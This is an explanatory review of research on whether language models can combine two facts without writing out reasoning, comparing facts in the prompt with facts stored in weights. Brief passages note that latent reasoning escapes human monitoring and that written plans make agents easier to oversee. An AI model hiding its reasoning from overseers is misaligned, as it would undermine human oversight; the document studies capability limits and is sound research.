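# Composing facts supplied in context versus facts stored in model weights

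## What does it take to combine two facts?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can use facts from two places. In-context facts are in the prompt, the text that the model is reading. Stored facts are in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the model can state them even when they aren't in the prompt. Many questions require combining two facts, and whether a model can answer them depends heavily on where those facts are. Models that fail to combine two stored facts often succeed when the same two facts are in the prompt. Psychologists study a related problem in people, who learn connected facts on separate occasions and may or may not combine them later.

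### Two facts and the entity between them

Researchers usually write a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. In "Russ is married to Hay", the subject is Russ, the relation is "spouse" and the object is Hay. In "Hay was born in Showing", the subject is Hay, the relation is "birth city" and the object is Showing, an invented town. Both sentences come from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), in which Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up several hundred such couples and birthplaces for an experiment in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new material. Hay is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second, so answering the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires combining the two.

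This is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from Russ to Hay and the second from Hay to Showing. Hay is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts but does not appear in the question.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat each relation as a function from a subject to an object. If r₁(e₁) = e₂ and r₂(e₂) = e₃, the two-hop answer is r₂(r₁(e₁)), here birth-city(spouse(Russ)) = Showing. Because a function returns one value, they use only relations with a single object or one object much better known than the rest. "In which city was Hay born?" and "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" have the same answer, but the second question also requires identifying Russ's spouse as Hay, whom it doesn't name.

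### How a transformer handles a prompt

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in the largest, and each layer adds something to each vector. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the token "Hay" may also encode that Hay is a person and somebody's spouse. Such a vector is called the layer's representation of the word or entity.

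A layer has two working parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight the value at that position gets in the result. Leaving out a scaling constant, the output at position i is the sum over j of aᵢⱼvⱼ, where the weights aᵢⱼ come from the products qᵢ·kⱼ, rescaled to add up to one. Attention can therefore look up information in the prompt. If the prompt contains "Russ is married to Hay", a query that encodes "Russ's spouse" can match a key at "Hay", and attention copies the information there to the query's position.

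The second part, the feed-forward network (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), works on one token's vector at a time and cannot draw on the rest of the text, so what it adds comes from the weights. Beckmann and Queloz give an idealised example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Attention has brought "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together in one vector. The feed-forward network's first set of weights combines them into a single signal for the Golden Gate Bridge, a threshold filters out weak or accidental activations, and a second set of weights turns the signal into associated facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco and opened in 1937. In real networks, thousands of such associations overlap in the same weights, so no single weight holds the bridge's location.

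It is a good first approximation to say that feed-forward layers store facts, but there are known exceptions. The evidence that these layers are a main site of stored facts comes largely from studies that trace or edit particular facts inside trained models. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews this literature and calls it strong. But attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, also recall some facts, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, and the balance varies between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) scrambled the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the network's activations piece by piece to find which pieces brought back the right answer. The early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, while the early attention layers mattered most in Qwen-based models. A second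 test, which cut off those attention layers, barely changed the outcome in the Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the test, and a harsher version gave results consistent with the first test.

A forward pass runs the input through all the layers once and yields one token. The model appends that token to the text and runs again. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Beckmann and Queloz also point out that an attention head in layer 3 can draw only on what earlier tokens' vectors contain at layer 3. If the network identifies Russ's spouse only in layer 20, layer 10 cannot use the result at any position in the text during that pass.

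### Answering at once and answering in steps

A model can respond to the question about Russ's spouse in two ways. The first is written reasoning, or chain of thought, in which it writes something like "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." When the model has to produce the city, "Hay" is already in the text, and only a one-hop question about Hay remains. The model has output the bridge entity as a token and now receives it as input at the bottom layer, so it can use all its layers again for the second hop.

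In the second case, the model answers only "Showing". If it reached that answer by way of Hay, it has performed latent composition, meaning that both hops took place inside the network. Balesni and colleagues enforce this condition by instructing the model to answer directly, with no other text before or after. They also chose names that are single tokens for Llama 3, one of their models, so that it produces the whole answer in one forward pass and can't work anything out partway through a long name.

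Balesni and colleagues took up the question because the difference matters in practice. People can read and monitor steps that a model writes down, but without special tools they cannot read steps that stay in the activations.

### Four placements

Each of the two facts can be in the prompt or in the weights, which gives four placements. The question and the requirement to answer at once are the same in all four.

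| Where the facts are | Text before the question | What the network has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the prompt | Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing. | Find Hay in the text, then find Showing in the text |
| First in the prompt, second stored | Russ is married to Hay. | Find Hay in the text, and recall Hay's birth city from the weights |
| First stored, second in the prompt | Hay was born in Showing. | Recall Russ's spouse from the weights, then find the sentence about that person in the text |
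| Both stored | None | Recall Hay from the weights, then use that internal result to recall Showing |

When both facts are in the prompt, the network can combine them using attention alone. Balesni and colleagues speculate that this makes the task easier, since the network can attend to both sentences together and need not retrieve anything from its feed-forward layers. The task is still not trivial, because the network has to chain one lookup to another.

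The two mixed placements make different demands on the network, although they look symmetrical in the table. When the prompt contains "Russ is married to Hay", the network can start recalling facts about Hay at the token for Hay's name. Beckmann and Queloz report strong evidence that transformers typically recall facts at the subject's own token, where later tokens can access them. Hay's birth city may therefore already be available when the question arrives, and attention only has to retrieve it. When the stored fact is the marriage, the network must recall Hay from the weights before it has anything to match against the sentence about Hay's birth.

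When both facts are stored, Hay's name appears nowhere in the text. The network has to build a representation of Hay from "Russ's spouse" early enough that the layers above can use it to recall the second fact. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a network that learns "Hay was born in Showing" from text receives Hay as a word at the bottom of the stack, but in the two-hop question its upper layers receive Hay only as a pattern of activations produced by lower layers. In the eight-layer transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on symbolic facts, this pattern was in place by layer 5, leaving the remaining layers to get from it to the answer. A network that can complete "Hay was born in" may still be unable to do this.

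### How researchers measure composition

A model may get a two-hop question wrong because it lacks one of the facts. Researchers therefore first test each fact alone, with "Who is Russ married to?" and "In which city was Hay born?", and use the results to interpret the model's answer to the two-hop question. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. A model that correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions, such as a person's date of birth, got only about 1% right when asked for the same kind of detail about a person's friend or enemy, a gap too large for missing facts to explain.

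Correct answers need a check too, because some come from guessing, and a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer plausible answers. In a test reported in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt contains three people's birth years, three statements linking people born in the same year, and a question that requires following one link and then reading off a year. A guess among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. The test uses three people because with only two, a guess would be right half the time. The best models, transformers with 8 billion parameters (weights), reached roughly 50%, which is weak compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. Having both facts in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them.

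Balesni and colleagues use a subtler baseline, because a model that has learned only that the answer must be a town from the fictional set will give those towns a higher probability without connecting any of them to Russ. They measure the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, once with the correct answers and once with the answers shuffled among the questions. If the two losses are the same, the model gives Showing, the correct town, no higher probability for Russ's spouse than for anyone else's. The comparison can detect faint signs of composition that accuracy would miss, because even a slight increase in the correct town's probability lowers the loss, whether or not that town becomes the model's first choice.

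Invented facts guard against a different error, in which a model gets the right answer without combining the facts. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model may answer "Yoko Ono" because her name often occurs near the song's title in its training text, without using the bridge entity, John Lennon. Such shortcuts are a persistent problem with real-world questions. No document outside the experiment connects Russ with Showing, so if a model has seen the two facts only in separate documents and reliably gives the right town, it must have combined them. The drawback is that a model learns invented facts through brief fine-tuning, and may store them differently from facts it saw many times in its original training. Balesni and colleagues raise this worry about their own experiment. It weakens conclusions drawn from a model's failure much more than those drawn from its success.

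Researchers usually summarize such tests with the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it answers both single-fact questions correctly. Suppose a model is given 1,000 two-hop questions and can answer both underlying single-fact questions for 600 of them. If it gets 360 of those 600 two-hop questions wrong, the gap is 360/600, or 60%. The other 400 questions are excluded, including any the model got right. Some papers define the gap in words that suggest dividing by all 1,000 questions, which would give 36% here, but that figure also depends on how many of the single facts the model knows.

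Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022 in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts and found that the gap persisted up to the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. Those models and the exact figures are now out of date.

The gap persisted in later models. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) found that it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39% in the largest, with 405 billion, but that the last increase in size, from 70 billion, brought no improvement. These figures are averages over four tasks with 100 examples each. Only two of the tasks chain facts about the world (a park's country and that country's capital, a book's author and the author's birth year); the others involve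 antonyms and arithmetic. In the same comparison, GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, a model from the same company that generates reasoning before it answers, had a gap of 18%. Neither is a current model, and the 18% doesn't measure latent composition, because o4-mini could write out the bridge entity before answering.

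## How well do models combine two facts given in the prompt?

Using invented couples and birthplaces, Balesni and colleagues found that language models can combine two facts in the prompt without writing out their reasoning. Weak scores on the birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* suggest that the task is much harder when the prompt also contains similar facts about other people. The way attention links one fact to another helps explain this difficulty.

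### How attention links two facts

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on a simplified version of the task and worked out what each layer did. Each fact in their prompts is a pair of neighbouring tokens. The example of Russ would become "Russ Hay" and "Hay Showing", mixed in with pairs about other people. The prompt would end with "Russ", and the correct next token would be "Showing".

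The trained network performs one step in each layer:

1. The second token of each pair attends to the token before it and copies that token's identity. The "Hay" in "Russ Hay" now also carries "Russ", and "Showing" also carries "Hay".
2. The query at the final "Russ" matches the token that carries "Russ", which is the "Hay" in "Russ Hay". Attention copies "Hay" to the end of the prompt.
3. The end of the prompt now carries "Hay", so its query matches "Showing", the token that also carries "Hay". Attention copies "Showing" to the end of the prompt, and the network outputs it.

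A token can hold information copied from another token without losing its own because the copied information occupies a separate part of its vector. Guo and colleagues found that the copied vectors were almost at right angles to the tokens' original ones. Their account of the mechanism, which they call sequential query, needs only attention and leaves out the feed-forward networks. In ordinary sentences, words such as "is married to" separate the names, so a real model would need extra steps to connect them.

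After 400 training steps, the network still spread its attention evenly over the pairs and could only distinguish possible answers from bridge entities. A bridge entity such as "Hay" appears once at the end of a pair and once at the start of another, while an answer such as "Showing" appears only at the end of a pair. The network raised a token's score for an appearance at the end and lowered it for an appearance at the start. These changes cancelled out for bridge entities, but all the possible answers in the prompt got about the same score, so the network could only guess among them. Its loss fell abruptly at around step 800, and its accuracy was perfect by step 10,000.

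To explain the sudden improvement, Guo and colleagues reduced the network to three numbers, α, β and γ, which set the strength of the three steps. Let S(u, M) = eᵘ/(eᵘ + M). This is the share of attention that the right token gets if its match score is u and M other tokens score zero. With 2N positions in the prompt, the shares in the three layers come to

w₁ = S(α, N), w₂ = S(βw₁, 2N), w₃ = S(γw₁w₂, 2N).

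Strengthening the last step has almost no effect until the earlier steps work, because w₃ depends on the product of w₁ and w₂. Once they begin to work, improving any step makes the others more useful, and all three numbers rise together. The three-number model cannot represent the guessing stage, yet its loss fell just as abruptly, at around step 1,000. This supports the view that the linking mechanism caused the drop in the full network, although reproducing a curve is weaker evidence than showing that the network fails without the mechanism.

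### Competing facts and guessing

Guo and colleagues then tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, on six kinds of short argument. One kind of prompt gives the genus of an invented species and the family of that genus, then stops just before the name of the species' family. They recorded the probability the model gave the first token of the right answer in a single forward pass. Adding one irrelevant chain, with its own genus and family, halved that probability in every subject area. With more irrelevant chains, the right answer was hardly more probable than any particular wrong one.

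The small network produced this pattern while it was guessing. The pattern also raises doubt about tests whose prompts contain only the two relevant facts, since a model can pass them by recognising which word could be an answer, without linking the facts.

The result changed after Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one competing chain. The model then gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains. A method that worked only for two chains would have failed on five, so the model had probably learned to follow the links. They had predicted this outcome from the small network, whose mechanism works for any number of chains. However, they inferred Llama 2's mechanism from its answers and did not trace it inside the model.

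With one competing chain, three other models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B, behaved much like Llama 2. With more competing chains, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 favoured the right answer, but OLMo did not. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models were close to the transition that the small network went through. All of these models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't establish a limit on what larger or newer models can do in one pass.

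### What a single layer cannot do

If a little fine-tuning is enough, the architecture itself can't be what stops these models. A theorem about transformers seems at first to contradict this. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then lists the profession of each mother, and ends with a question such as "What is the profession of John's mother?" In mathematical terms, the prompt describes two functions, g and f, and asks for f(g(x)). Each function has n possible inputs. Peng and colleagues prove that one attention layer with H heads, d numbers per head and p bits of precision cannot answer all such questions correctly if

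n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows the mothers, Faye knows the professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier one message but cannot talk to each other. Even if Grace gives Xavier the mother's name, Faye doesn't know whose profession he needs, so she must send the whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits. In a single attention layer, the tokens that list the professions play Faye's role. In each head, they affect the output only through a weighted sum of their values, which is d numbers, and their total weight, which is one more. If these numbers hold fewer bits than the list requires, two different lists will produce the same message, and the layer will get at least one question wrong.

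The limit applies only to long lists. For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits of precision, the right-hand side is 66,048 bits, so n has to exceed roughly 5,300, which means the prompt contains more than 10,000 facts. Even then, the theorem guarantees only some errors. If the list exceeds the layer's capacity by R bits, the layer answers wrongly with a probability of at least R/(3n log₂ n), averaged over all possible functions and questions. For 10,000 people, that probability is at least about 17%.

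A second layer removes the obstacle because its queries can depend on what the first layer found. In the story, Xavier learns the mother's name in one round and asks Faye only about that person in the next. Faye's reply then takes only log₂ n bits, or about 14 for 10,000 people. Guo's small network does the same when it copies "Hay" to the end of the prompt and uses it in the next query. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not hold for multiple layers. They also point out that the same argument can rule out a single lookup in one layer, for example when a prompt lists many birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?" The last token has to produce the answer, but in a single layer its query doesn't yet contain Einstein's name. The theorem is therefore as much about lookups made before the query contains the needed name as about combining facts.

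Later work on deeper networks treats each attention layer as another round of messages. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a hardness result of this kind for networks with L layers, but the composition problem it uses grows with L. A further result by Peng and colleagues holds for any fixed number of layers if a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is true. It covers problems such as deciding whether a chain of steps of any length connects two points. Neither result rules out a model with dozens of layers following two links.

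### Order, position and distance

Tests on ordinary text show that the order of the two facts affects how well models combine them. Under the mechanism that Guo and colleagues describe, order should make no difference, because the model links the facts at the end of the prompt, after both have appeared.

*Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) rearranged the documents that models read before answering a question. Fine-tuned models did best when the documents followed the order of the reasoning, starting with the document for the first hop. One possible cause is the causal mask, which in most current language models stops a token from attending to later ones. If "Hay was born in Showing" comes before "Russ is married to Hay", the model can't use the marriage when it processes the sentence about the birth.

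This would hurt a model that links facts while it reads. Guo and colleagues describe a hypothetical mechanism of this type, which they took from earlier theoretical work and did not find in their own network. At the word "Showing", the model attends to the earlier "Hay" and copies "Russ" from it, so it can later go directly from the question about Russ to "Showing". The order effect would make sense if larger models do something similar. But the mask can't be the whole explanation, since *Masking in Multi-hop QA* found the same preference in the Flan-T5 models, which read a prompt in both directions.

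Studies disagree about whether the distance between the two facts matters. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) inserted more and more irrelevant documents between the two relevant ones, which were in different languages, and performance fell. It fell further when the inserted documents were on the same topic, and reversing the order of the hops lowered it again. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) placed the two relevant documents one to five positions apart within the same region of the prompt, and accuracy changed by only about three percentage points. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that inserting documents also adds competing material, whereas moving the relevant ones does not.

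Position had a larger effect. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, moving both relevant documents from the beginning of the prompt to the end lowered Ministral-8B's accuracy by almost 15 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need two or more facts. The model answered 29.7% of the questions correctly with both documents at the beginning, 18.7% with both in the middle, and 21.5% with one in each place, which is below the 24.2% average of the first two figures. A fact in a good position doesn't make up for one that the model overlooks, because the answer depends on both.

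### Many similar facts

Filler that resembles the relevant passage lowers accuracy more than added length does. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) shows this for Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, a set of ordinary search queries not written to require two hops. When the filler was easy to distinguish from the relevant passage, lengthening the prompt from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered accuracy only from 89% to 87%. At 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 72.5% when a tenth of the filler was hard to distinguish, and to 62% when all of it was. A two-hop question requires two such lookups, so if each succeeded 62% of the time, independently of the other, both would succeed only 38% of the time.

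Failed lookups can't explain every poor result, however. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, filled prompts with invented facts about how strongly drugs bind to their targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, retrieved single facts with 100% accuracy from a list of 500 and with at least 99% accuracy from lists of up to 7,000. But it correctly answered only 6 of 19 two-hop questions (31.6%) about a list of 500 facts. If the only difficulty were finding each fact, it should have answered nearly all of them.

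This result is weak evidence because the test had only 19 questions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 54%. Zahn and Chana don't name the model used for this test, so the perfect retrieval may have come from a different model. Their sample question is also harder than following a link from A to B to C. It asks for a measurement of "the drug that inhibits both EGFR and ALK", two protein targets, so a model has to compare the drugs listed for each target. Accuracy rose to 78.9% when a separate system looked up the relevant facts, but that system also split each question into its hops, so the gain doesn't come only from removing the other 498 facts.

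A much larger test better shows how models perform when they can write out their reasoning. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) collected 2,598 answers from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B. The questions came from three standard sets, some of which go beyond two hops, and each came with both necessary and irrelevant passages. Human screeners had first removed a third of the original 1,300 questions because their answers did not follow uniquely from the passages. The models answered 81.4% correctly.

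About a fifth of the responses contained a written step that the passages didn't support. In only 69 responses (2.7%), every step was sound and together they established the right answer, but the model gave a different one. For example, one response worked out that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, then named *Please Give* as the film with the older director.

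Even the 81.4% may overstate how often models combine facts, because some questions in these sets can be answered without doing so. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, found signs of this in HotpotQA, one of the three sets that Chu and colleagues used. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, answered 83 of 100 questions correctly when the prompt held only the two necessary passages, and 73 when four-fifths of the material was irrelevant. In the second case it identified both necessary passages for only 66 questions, so it must have answered at least seven correctly without identifying both. *REALHOP* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests with long prompts, because hiding the facts in more text doesn't ensure that a question needs all of them.

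Removing shortcuts can introduce a different difficulty. *CRiT-QA* (2026) uses counterfactual chains, whose facts contradict the real world, and adds a misleading chain for every hop. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's 2025 model, matched the expected answer exactly on 44.9% of two-hop questions and 45.1% of three-hop questions, so chain length evidently wasn't its main problem. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and counterfactual facts conflict with what the model has stored. In another of Zhang's tests, on two-hop science questions, accuracy fell from 97% to 75% when the prompt contained a false fact, and in 20% of cases the model gave the answer that would be right in the real world.

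Models can generally combine facts from the prompt easily when the prompt is short, contains few competing facts and doesn't contradict what the model has stored. When there are competing facts, models of 8 to 32 billion parameters still answer about four in five questions correctly if they write out their reasoning. When models of 7 or 8 billion parameters must answer in a single forward pass, their accuracy can fall almost to chance, but training on 1,000 examples was enough to correct this in Llama 2.

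## What happens when both facts were taught by fine-tuning?

A thousand training examples were enough to teach Llama 2 to combine facts in its prompt, but training helps much less when the facts are in the weights. Balesni and colleagues trained four models on several hundred invented marriages and birthplaces, along with thousands of examples of two-hop questions answered directly. The models could then recall the new facts almost perfectly and combine them in written reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without it.

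### The training material

The experiment used 693 triplets, each naming a person, their spouse and the spouse's birthplace, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. Each triplet yields four question-and-answer pairs. One covers the marriage, one covers the birthplace, and two ask the two-hop question, one with a direct answer and the other with written reasoning. The training data included all four pairs for 450 triplets. For the other 243, it included only the two single-fact pairs, and the two-hop questions served as the test.

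| | Single facts | Two-hop question, written reasoning | Two-hop question, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated triplets | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 test triplets | Training | Test | Test |

Templates supplied 30 wordings of every pair, because a model that sees a fact in only one wording may learn the sentence without learning the fact. This gives 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training examples, of which 13,500 show a direct answer to a two-hop question.

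Because the people are invented, a model can't have memorised the answers to the test questions. The 450 demonstrations directly train it to give the right town at once, so a failure on the test can't be explained by a lack of practice at answering such questions in one go. A model can learn the demonstrated answers by memorising the birthplace of each person's spouse as a separate fact, or by learning to look up the spouse and then the spouse's birthplace. Memorising is enough for the 450 demonstrated triplets, but only the second method works for the other 243.

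### Recall without composition

The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. Each went through the training material once. Every test question followed 20 solved examples. For Llama and Qwen, whose weights are public, Balesni and colleagues also restricted direct answers to the towns in the test set. The examples and the restriction make the task easier, which strengthens a negative result.

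Llama answered the single-fact questions perfectly and most of the two-hop questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. When it had to answer the two-hop questions directly, its average accuracy over three training runs was zero. The other models showed the same contrast. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini when both reasoned in writing, probably because of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Other researchers had found that GPT-4o generalises less well from facts taught this way.

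If all 243 test triplets have different towns, a random guess is right only about 0.4% of the time, so a model slightly better than chance would still score close to zero. But the loss showed no sign of composition either, since throughout training Llama and Qwen had about the same loss on the correct towns as on towns shuffled among the questions. They learned what kind of word to answer with, but nothing detectable about which town belonged to which person.

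A model could have learned the answers to the single-fact questions by rote, because those questions had the same wording as the training examples. The results with written reasoning largely remove this concern. To write that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, a model has to recall both facts in response to a question it has never seen.

Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama on reduced versions of the material, one without the examples of written reasoning and another without any two-hop examples. Both changes made Llama much worse at answering new questions with written reasoning, while direct answers stayed at chance in every version. The examples of written reasoning therefore taught Llama something it could apply to new people. It had probably just memorised the answers in the direct examples, since the same number of those didn't help it answer new questions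 directly.

### Two failed repairs

A network can complete both hops in one forward pass only if it recalls the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this order. But if each fact ended up in a random layer, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50% if nothing else were wrong. It should be higher if the network stores some facts in more than one place. Zero accuracy therefore suggests that order isn't the only cause of the failure.

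Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by controlling where Llama stored the facts. They trained it first on the marriages, updating only layers 0 to 12 of 32, then on the birthplaces, updating only layers 12 to 24, and finally on the two-hop examples, updating all layers. They ran the three stages twice because a network trained in stages tends to forget earlier material. The loss on direct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

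The test was confounded because training in stages also damaged single-fact recall and written reasoning, so the model lacked some of the facts it needed. The last stage could also have changed where the facts were stored. Even so, if order had been the main obstacle, far more direct answers should have been correct.

The second repair targeted the bridge entity. Ordinary training compares only the model's final answer with the correct one. A network that has memorised "Showing" as the answer to a question about Russ's spouse gets the same low loss as one that works it out through Hay. The researchers therefore added a second term to the loss:

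L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary loss on the answer, L_aux is low when the network represents the bridge entity, and c sets the weight of the added term. They applied L_aux at layer 10, to the vector h at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse". They tried two versions:

- In the first, they passed h through the network's own output step, as if layer 10 were the last layer. L_aux is low if the word that comes out is "Hay".
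- In the second, they compared h with the vector that the network uses for "Hay" as an input word. L_aux is low if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

With both versions, the network learned to represent the right bridge entity for the training questions but not for the test questions. In the first version, the loss on new bridge entities was near 10, which means the right name got a probability of about 1 in 22,000. In the second, the similarity was around 0.2, where 1 is perfect. Neither version improved direct answers to the two-hop questions.

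This repair failed at its first step. Llama had learned who Russ's spouse was, but when "Russ's spouse" appeared in a new two-hop question, it did not reliably represent Hay at layer 10. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a network that did represent Hay would then recall Showing. Balesni and colleagues also acknowledge that L_aux trains the network to represent the bridge entity but not to use it. They suspect that a representation suited to producing "Hay" as an answer may not work as the input to a second lookup.

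### When the facts share a document or a prompt

Llama did better on direct two-hop questions when both facts appeared in the same training document. It answered some correctly, and its loss was better than chance. In this version, the marriage always came before the birthplace, and the rest of the set-up stayed the same. The order matters because of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer questions that lead from B back to A.

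In real documents, other material often separates two related facts. Adding sentences about the couple's heights and their love of climbing made little difference, but adding facts about other couples lowered accuracy. Accuracy stayed above chance with three other triplets in each document and fell to chance with ten, although the loss with ten was still lower than on shuffled answers.

It isn't clear that the model was combining the facts in these cases. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a shared document makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing", because the town follows the name in the same text. A model could learn this association without using Hay. The distractors don't exclude this shortcut. In a document about four couples, all four towns follow Russ's name, so a model that only associated him with those towns and picked one at random would be right a quarter of the time, far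 more often than if it guessed among all the towns in the test. To show composition, the model would have to favour Showing over the other towns in the same document, and the researchers did not report that comparison.

They also tested Llama with both facts in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The prompt gave the facts from the relevant triplet and ten other triplets in random order, followed by the two-hop question. Llama again had some success with direct answers. Guessing randomly among the eleven towns would be right 9% of the time, so non-zero accuracy doesn't establish composition here either. But Llama had never been trained on these facts, so it can't have relied on a learned association between Russ and Showing.

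### Why learning two facts need not link them

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, offer a mathematical explanation for why separate training fails. They analyse how the weights of a one-layer transformer change as it learns short symbolic sentences. A sentence such as "Russ → Hay" gives a direct link, and "Russ ⇝ Showing" gives the indirect link that follows from two direct ones. The training set contains all three links for some triplets, but only the two direct links for the test triplets. This split is much like the one between Balesni's 450 and 243 triplets, but without the written reasoning.

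In this simplified network, all stored knowledge comes down to a table Y with one row and one column for every token. After a sentence that begins with entity x, the probability that the next token is z is

p(z | x) = exp(Y_xz) / Σ_w exp(Y_xw),

where the sum runs over all M tokens in the vocabulary. When the network trains on a sentence that leads from x to z, the entries in row x change as follows, with η as the learning rate:

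- Y_xz rises by η(1 − p(z | x)).
- Every other entry Y_xw falls by η p(w | x).

No other row changes. "Russ → Hay" raises the entry for Hay in Russ's row and slightly lowers the rest, including Showing. "Hay → Showing" changes only Hay's row. Nothing in the training set raises the entry for Showing in Russ's row. Indirect links for other people don't help, because they change only those people's rows. Zhu and colleagues call this intransitivity. They prove that with enough training, the probability of each direct link approaches 1, while the probability of Showing after "Russ ⇝" never exceeds 1/M, the level of a random guess over the whole vocabulary.

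The same reasoning explains the reversal curse. Training from Russ to Hay raises the entry for Hay in Russ's row, but the reverse question depends on the entry for Russ in Hay's row, which this training doesn't change.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The network has one layer, each entity is a single token whose vector is orthogonal to the others, and the table starts with all zeros. The last token of the input also can't attend to itself. Since that token is the arrow, the prediction depends only on the entity before it, and the formula contains no term for the relation. The network would therefore give the same answer to "Russ →" and "Russ ⇝", so no training could make it answer both the one-hop and the two-hop question correctly. For this reason, the theorem is weak evidence about deeper networks, but the idea that learning one link may leave the others unchanged doesn't depend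 on this limitation.

Experiments with deeper networks support that idea. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer on 140 complete triplets and the direct links of 60 others. After 3,000 passes through the data, it predicted the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing indirect links. The scores leading from A to C had hardly changed. Results were similar with 12 and 48 layers and with names of two or three tokens. These networks can distinguish the two arrows and have enough layers for a second lookup, so the one-layer limits can't explain their failure. But 140 demonstrations are few, and the networks had no other knowledge or language to build on.

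The one exception was when all three entities in a triplet shared a token, as in "A7", "B7" and "C7". The network could then complete indirect links it had never seen. It had learned to keep the number and change the letter, which doesn't require the bridge entity.

The account also fits Balesni's experiment with shared documents. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a single training sequence contains both steps, a model may learn to go from A to C directly. Training can therefore strengthen the link between Russ and Showing when the two facts share a document, but not when they are in separate documents.

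### Is fine-tuning a fair stand-in for pretraining?

The first version of the Balesni paper, titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, presented the failure as evidence that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without written reasoning. It also raised the possibility that this is a fundamental limitation, like the reversal curse. If so, AI agents would have to write out their plans, which would make them easier to oversee.

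Balesni and colleagues later retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* and narrowed its claim. Models still failed to combine two separately taught facts, but a new experiment showed that they can combine a newly taught fact with one learned in pretraining. The revised conclusion is that an apparent limitation may come from an experimental set-up that differs from how models normally learn.

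There is some reason to think fine-tuned facts are typical of facts stored in weights. The models could use them in written reasoning about new questions, so they had learned more than fixed sentences. The reversal curse appears in models that learned their facts in pretraining, from natural or synthetic text, as well as in fine-tuned models, so at least one failure of this kind doesn't depend on when the model learned the facts.

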